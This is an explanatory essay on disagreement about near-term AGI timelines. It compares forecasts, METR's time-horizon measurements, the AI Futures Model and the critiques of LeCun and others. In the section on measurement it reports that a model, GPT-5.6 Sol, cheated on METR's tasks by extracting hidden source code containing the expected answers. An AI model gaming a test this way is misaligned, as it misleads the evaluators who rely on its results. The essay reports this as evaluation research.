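# How to weigh disagreement about near-term AGI timelines

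## What the forecasts say and what they are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. For decades researchers treated it as a distant goal. At the end of 2026, some of the people closest to the technology expect it within two or three years. Others who know much the same facts expect it around 2040 or 2050, and still others doubt that current methods will lead to AGI at all. Anyone planning a career, a research programme or a law around the arrival of AGI has to decide how to weigh these differing views.

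A careful AGI timeline is a probability distribution. It gives the chance that AGI arrives in each future year and the chance that it never arrives. Journalists often report a timeline as a single date, and much confusion comes from reducing the distribution to one number.

### Reading a timeline

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AGI early. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo estimated, year by year, the probability of an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

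Kokotajlo's curve climbs steeply to a peak in 2028, then falls slowly over decades. That makes 2028 the most likely single year, or mode, but he gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which he gave even odds, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

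So "2028", "2030" and "somewhere between next year and the 2050s" are all fair reports of the same distribution, but they give listeners very different impressions. Ord, who thinks everyone's distribution should be about this broad, complains that people hear "four years" as "three to five years". He also suspects that some disagreements about timelines are really about which part of the distribution to discuss. Someone worried about AI focuses on the early years, because even a modest chance of upheaval within a few years is alarming. A more conservative commentator points out that the later years hold more of the probability. Ord says both are right about his own distribution.

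### What is supposed to arrive

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions that forecasters and companies use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". The milestone in Kokotajlo's curve, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is much more demanding because the system must equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

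Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and sensibly plan for it, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, they can't agree on when they entered it. He thinks the mist has begun to form around us. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set a higher standard, but he calls the matter debatable.

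Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ord defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

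Forecasters also differ in which stage they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the developer's laboratory; when it is deployed in products and workflows that many people use; and when society changes measurably, in its productivity, its labour markets or the balance of power between states. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electric power, for example, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. The lag may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Distinguishing the stages still resolves some disputes, since a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

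### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo's spring curve is already out of date. His group, the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts roughly every quarter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates only slightly closer.

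On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, a range that covers the differences among them. Kokotajlo's spring curve had implied somewhere between 10% and 28%. The biggest influence on the forecasters' update was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

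Five of the forecasts in the table below come from three interviews. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his forecast to the *Wall Street Journal* in October, and Kanchwala reports it in *'It's Soon'*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the other two interviews in November. *Paul Christiano* (2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for forecasting later dates.

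Two groups complete the list. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, with about 1,900 users forecasting on this question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's latest figures on AGI.

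| Holder | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 16 Nov 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if development does not slow | Patel |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
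| Ege Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | The same | Around 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Metaculus community | Second half of 2026 | First "general AI system", on a four-part test that includes robotics | Median Nov 2030; middle half Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 | Metaculus |
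| Toby Ord | Spring 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

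The second-to-last column mixes several kinds of estimate. Hassabis attached no probability to his two to three years, so readers cannot tell whether he meant a median, a most likely date or something firmer. Christiano's figure assumes that developers do not slow down.

The LEAP date needs the most care because it is conditional. The panel's experts estimated the chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year in which that would happen if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. If we treat these as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly legitimate, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s, so a headline that read "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be too early by most of a decade.

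### Where the gaps come from

Some of the spread in the table arises only because the forecasts are about different milestones. For example, Metaculus also runs a question on the first "weakly general" AI. About the same number of forecasters give a median of September 2027, three years before the Metaculus date for the "general" system.

Even the stricter question defines AGI oddly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that its test is too hard in requiring robotic skills, which lag behind other AI skills, and too easy in not requiring long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight. An AI could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. So the November 2030 median can't be compared with Kokotajlo's or Erdil's as if all three forecast the same event. In surveys of AI researchers, changing only the wording of the question can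 move the median by decades.

The gap between Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts probably reflects both a difference in what they were forecasting and a disagreement about timing. In spring, Ord's median was 2038 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. But Ord was forecasting AI that is already doubling the pace of science, which probably comes some time after AI that only equals the best experts. It is hard to say how much of the eight-year gap this explains.

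Different definitions can hardly explain the whole gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's standard of skill is, if anything, lower, since it requires matching the 90th-percentile professional, while TED-AI requires matching the very best. LEAP also requires that the system be for sale and not too expensive, which could well add a few years to the forecast, but hardly twenty.

When people answered explains a little more of the gap. LEAP's experts replied in April and May, before the evidence that led Kokotajlo's group to change its forecasts in November, and forecasts shifted quickly in between. A June copy of the Metaculus page still shows a median of February 2033 for the general system, more than two years later than the figure in the table. But nothing suggests that a new poll would close most of the gap.

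The exchange between Kokotajlo and Erdil is the best available evidence of disagreement about a fixed milestone. Patel asked them both about the same event and deadline. Their answers differ largely because they disagree about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. This is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips and progress accelerates. Erdil puts the chance of such a loop within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than half.

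How large that disagreement seems depends on how it is stated. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which sounds like a very large gap. Stated as probabilities for the next few years, the same views are something over one in two for Kokotajlo and about one in five for Erdil. The two men agreed that this was not a huge difference and that a serious plan was needed at either probability. Ord reproduces an earlier comparison that shows a similar pattern. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape, stretched to different lengths, and they overlapped a good deal.

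Definitions account for part of the spread, but a real difference of opinion remains. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that people across the field with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely.

### How far everyone has moved

Forecasters disagree about timelines, but their estimates have moved earlier. Matthew Barnett posed the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020. The median forecast that year was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues; by early 2026 it was about 2033, and it has since fallen to 2030. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences moved their median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

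Superforecasters also appear to have shortened their timelines, though the forecasts come from different people answering different questions. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The superforecasters on the 2026 LEAP panel gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

Hassabis has shortened his AGI estimate within a year. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in April he called AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and by October he said two to three.

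The forecasts have moved in both directions. The Metaculus median rose by about two years between early 2025 and early 2026, then fell again. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of remote work was once 2027. He later pushed his dates back, but by November 2026 he had made them earlier again.

Ord quotes an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, whose title sums up the longer trend: "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short." Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with short timelines thought AGI might be ten to twenty years off, and that preparation should start because it would take so long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next thirty years, and thought it might not come this century. By that older usage, Erdil has short timelines, since his median is fourteen years away. Even the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 falls within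 the thirty years that people with long timelines used to rule out.

People who still disagree when forecasting the same milestone broadly hold one of three views. Some think that present methods, increasingly applied to AI research itself, will produce general intelligence within a few years. Others think that current deep learning lacks something that general intelligence needs and that more computing power will not supply. Erdil and those who reason like him expect general intelligence to take a decade or more, because they doubt that AI research will accelerate itself as fast as Kokotajlo believes.

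## The case for general intelligence within a few years

People who expect AGI before about 2030 reason mostly from trends. They expect the inputs to AI development to keep growing for several more years, and measured ability to keep rising with them. They also think the abilities researchers now measure are close to those needed to automate AI research, and that no missing ingredient will stop the trend before that happens. If they are right, AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI, and a software intelligence explosion could supply any abilities still missing.

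The conclusion depends on all of these premises. There is plenty of data on inputs and measured abilities, but much less on whether those abilities are the ones that matter for general intelligence.

### The inputs

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028. The first is pretraining, which teaches a model to predict huge quantities of text. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The third is test-time compute, which lets a model calculate for longer before it answers. The fourth is agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. In October, Todd looked back in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that all four had kept working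 so far.

Revenue helps pay for this growth. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

Reinforcement learning is the input whose growth is most likely to slow. It began as a small share of computing budgets, so developers could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but still concluded that the current pace suggested a median of three years to AGI. Lifland and Kokotajlo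 (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. The short-timeline view therefore needs today's growth to last only until AI is doing enough of the research to make up for the slowdown.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most influential evidence that AI ability increases with the inputs is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

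The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, goes like this:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
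3. METR connects the AI model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. Analysts fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*k*). The two horizons therefore grow at the same rate if *k* stays constant, and METR has found the two trends to be very similar.

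A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

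Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
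| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The uncertainty is large. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours at a 50% success rate and 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, but the recent trend is faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the new suite, because the old one gave 165 days for models released since 2023. METR's later fit for the same period is 129 days, a little over four months.

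The trend has also fallen short of some people's expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and METR's 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but it had reached only about two. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps, even though several companies had by then trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

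### An extrapolation

If the 80% horizon keeps growing from its April 2026 level of 3.1 hours, it would need about 5.75 doublings to reach a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long. It would need 9.3 doublings to reach a year of work, which is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon of one work-month | 80% horizon of one work-year |
|---|---|---|
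| 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 |

METR has measured both doubling times, and the choice between them moves the one-year date by more than two years. The starting value matters less because its confidence interval covers about one doubling in either direction, which shifts each date by roughly four to seven months.

Measurements from the end of 2026 will give an early hint of which row is closer. A four-month doubling time implies an 80% horizon of about 12 hours in December, and a seven-month doubling time implies about 7 hours. Todd had forecast about 6 hours for the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track. His forecast seems closer to the slower row, but the April model was an unusually big jump from the 70 to 90 minutes of February's models, so growth measured from April may look slower than the underlying trend.

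The table gives dates for horizons. To turn these into a date for AGI, or even for automated coding, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues, is the most detailed public attempt to turn these trends into dates. It described a path from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its timeline was closer to the group's most likely dates than to their medians, so it did not forecast even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2027. In August 2026, the group estimated that events had moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

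In December 2025, the group replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which starts from growth in computing power and research staff. The model combines hardware and better methods into effective compute, which is roughly the amount of training compute that developers would have needed to reach the same ability with older software. The group then estimates how much effective compute would produce an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers. The group originally based that estimate on METR's time horizon.

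As simulated AI takes over coding, and later judging which experiments are worth running (a skill the group calls "research taste"), research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. Each author enters ranges for the uncertain quantities, many simulated runs produce a distribution of dates, and the author then adjusts that distribution by judgement.

The December model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. They also came to think that AI had been helping researchers less when *AI 2027* came out than they had believed at the time. Lifland had already distrusted the old model. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for errors he could not identify.

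By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again, with Lifland's median for an automated coder going from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's shifting by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed this to a faster trend on METR's revised suite and to new AI models staying on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. On a steady trend, that change alone brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or six to eleven months.

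Such a large revision based on an impression of one AI model exposed a weakness in the method. In its August update, the group acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will steepen as AI improves. So the group added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive.

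The forecasters trust coding uplift most. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. In a simplified version of the model, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. (Uplift − 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

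That calculation is easy to follow, but plausible values for two of its inputs, the doubling time and present uplift, can move the date by more than two years. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. If present uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of developers, it becomes May 2029. At 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, it becomes spring 2030. METR thought its study underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a floor.

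The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The method extends that relationship and relies on a guess about what a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and the share of computing power spent on serving customers, as well as on the models' ability.

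All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the main parameters for each method. The group also admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's distribution for his own inputs was too narrow, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

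All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A pause, a new law or a war over Taiwan would delay general intelligence without showing that the reasoning was wrong.

Within three months the model had failed a test. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 if METR's November estimate of the company's pace was right. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

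The group now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Among the simulated runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

The model underestimated progress, and this error favours short timelines. But the model also gave the actual result a very low probability, which is a reason to trust the model less, including its dates for what comes next. An investigation into the cause of the error was inconclusive.

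### Whether the measurements hold up

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

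Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

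METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors worked on its harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

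The statistician William Fithian found a different distortion in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). By his analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth since then. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of about 17 hours a year later. That is about three doublings in 12 months, all of them above the range where gains are easier.

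Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability* (2026), arguing that AI ability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, a chart can't show whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. Forecasters can still extrapolate time horizons, but they need a separate argument about what an AI with a horizon of a month or a year could do.

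### From coding tests to AI research

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike the work in most jobs. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The differences are large even within software. Compared with METR's suite, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times lower on a random selection of tasks inside AI companies. The author had expected the first gap to be about fourfold. A critic of the METR trend would predict this pattern, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check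 success automatically.

Proponents reply that a gap in level only causes a delay. If the horizon for real research work is three times shorter but grows at the same rate, it lags by 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Even a tenfold gap adds only about 13 months. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, and the Redwood piece reported no sign that the gap for companies' internal tasks was growing quickly. The reply holds for skills that improve along with the rest, but it fails for any skill that improves much more slowly, most likely judgement.

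Several tests from late 2026 measured judgement directly. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their performance on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially.

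In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

None of this rules out a large speed-up while people still supply the judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, but the study was a pilot with a single task whose goal was easy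 to measure.

The strongest evidence for short timelines comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of benchmark scores, then about 29 points a year from October 2025. METR estimated that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

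Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, but METR's staff had little reason to exaggerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

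The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then grew doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments.

Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers report about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up as high as 12-fold. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. He calculates that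 this implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

The same doubt applies to the uplift method in the AI Futures Model, which relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at the company for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Kokotajlo's group replies that if staff always exaggerate to the same degree, a rapid rise in their answers still reflects a rapid rise in uplift. This is a fair defence of the doubling time but not of the starting value, and lowering that value from 2 to 1.2 delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by a year.

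On balance, there is good evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research, though little reliable evidence of how much. The evidence gives little support to the idea that AI will soon be able to do this research without humans.

### Whether anything stops the trend first

The premise that nothing essential is missing is the hardest to test because the people who hold it argue from the absence of an obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

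Proponents point to obstacles that earlier forecasters expected but that did not stop AI. Their best example is mathematics. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but those tests, like the mathematics problems, had checkable answers.

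Tadepalli thinks the important gap is the later one, between a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that equals top experts at everything. An AI could automate machine-learning research and still lack data on other work, where results arrive slowly and are hard to score. METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence on this step. Readers who already believed that better AI research leads quickly to general ability therefore have good reason to shorten their timelines after reading it, but those who doubted that link have much less.

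### What would count against this view

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had forecast powerful AI without forecasting the steps leading to it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are specific enough to test before powerful AI arrives.

A sustained return to a seven-month doubling time would be the most direct evidence against the view, provided METR has enough long tasks to detect it. If revenue growth fell well below the tenfold annual pace of Anthropic's past few years, that would weaken both the revenue method and the expectation that companies can keep buying more computing power. On Kokotajlo's August figures, coding uplift should reach about 5 by mid-2027. Randomised experiments like METR's pilot could show whether it does, especially if they include open-ended tasks.

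The view would also look weaker if AI kept improving at coding through 2027 while METR's staff still found AI's research designs useless. That would suggest that judgement is not simply following the general trend a year or so behind. Evidence against the view would also include Anthropic's index slowing back towards 15 points a year while AI took on more of the company's research, because something other than research labour would then be limiting progress.

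Economic statistics are a poor test of short AGI timelines for now. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and in the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up research before it automates work in general.

The clearest deadline is the end of 2027. If AI companies still depend on human researchers then, the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will have failed. The broader view that general intelligence will arrive within a few years could still be right, because Kokotajlo's spring 2026 distribution put most of the probability after 2027, and a delay of a year or two would be well within it.

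## The case that current deep learning will fall short

Anyone who expects AGI by 2030 has to believe either that current methods can reach it or that they will soon help build something that can. Many researchers doubt the first claim. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that drew on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

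That question gives no date and doesn't define a current approach. Some respondents may have had in mind language models that only predict text, whereas the systems of late 2026 also go through long reinforcement learning, use tools and keep notes. Most of these researchers thought something was missing, but we can't tell from their answers what they thought it was or how long they expected the search to take.

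The best-known critics make more specific arguments, but they disagree about what current deep learning lacks. The results of 2026 have weakened some of these arguments much more than others.

### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in founding deep learning, is now the most prominent critic of language models. He has called the bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, April 2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to them.

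LeCun thinks that training on text doesn't reliably produce the ability to plan actions in the physical world. Language models learn to predict the next word. This works well for code and mathematics, where the sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world can't be predicted in such detail. An agent that acts there needs a world model, a system that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change if it takes a given action. The agent can then compare several courses of action without trying them and choose one that reaches its goal.

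Yann LeCun's latest evidence is about robots. Speaking in Seoul in October, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training, as Jo reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026). He also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours and that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The driving comparison slightly overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because teenagers have had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson.

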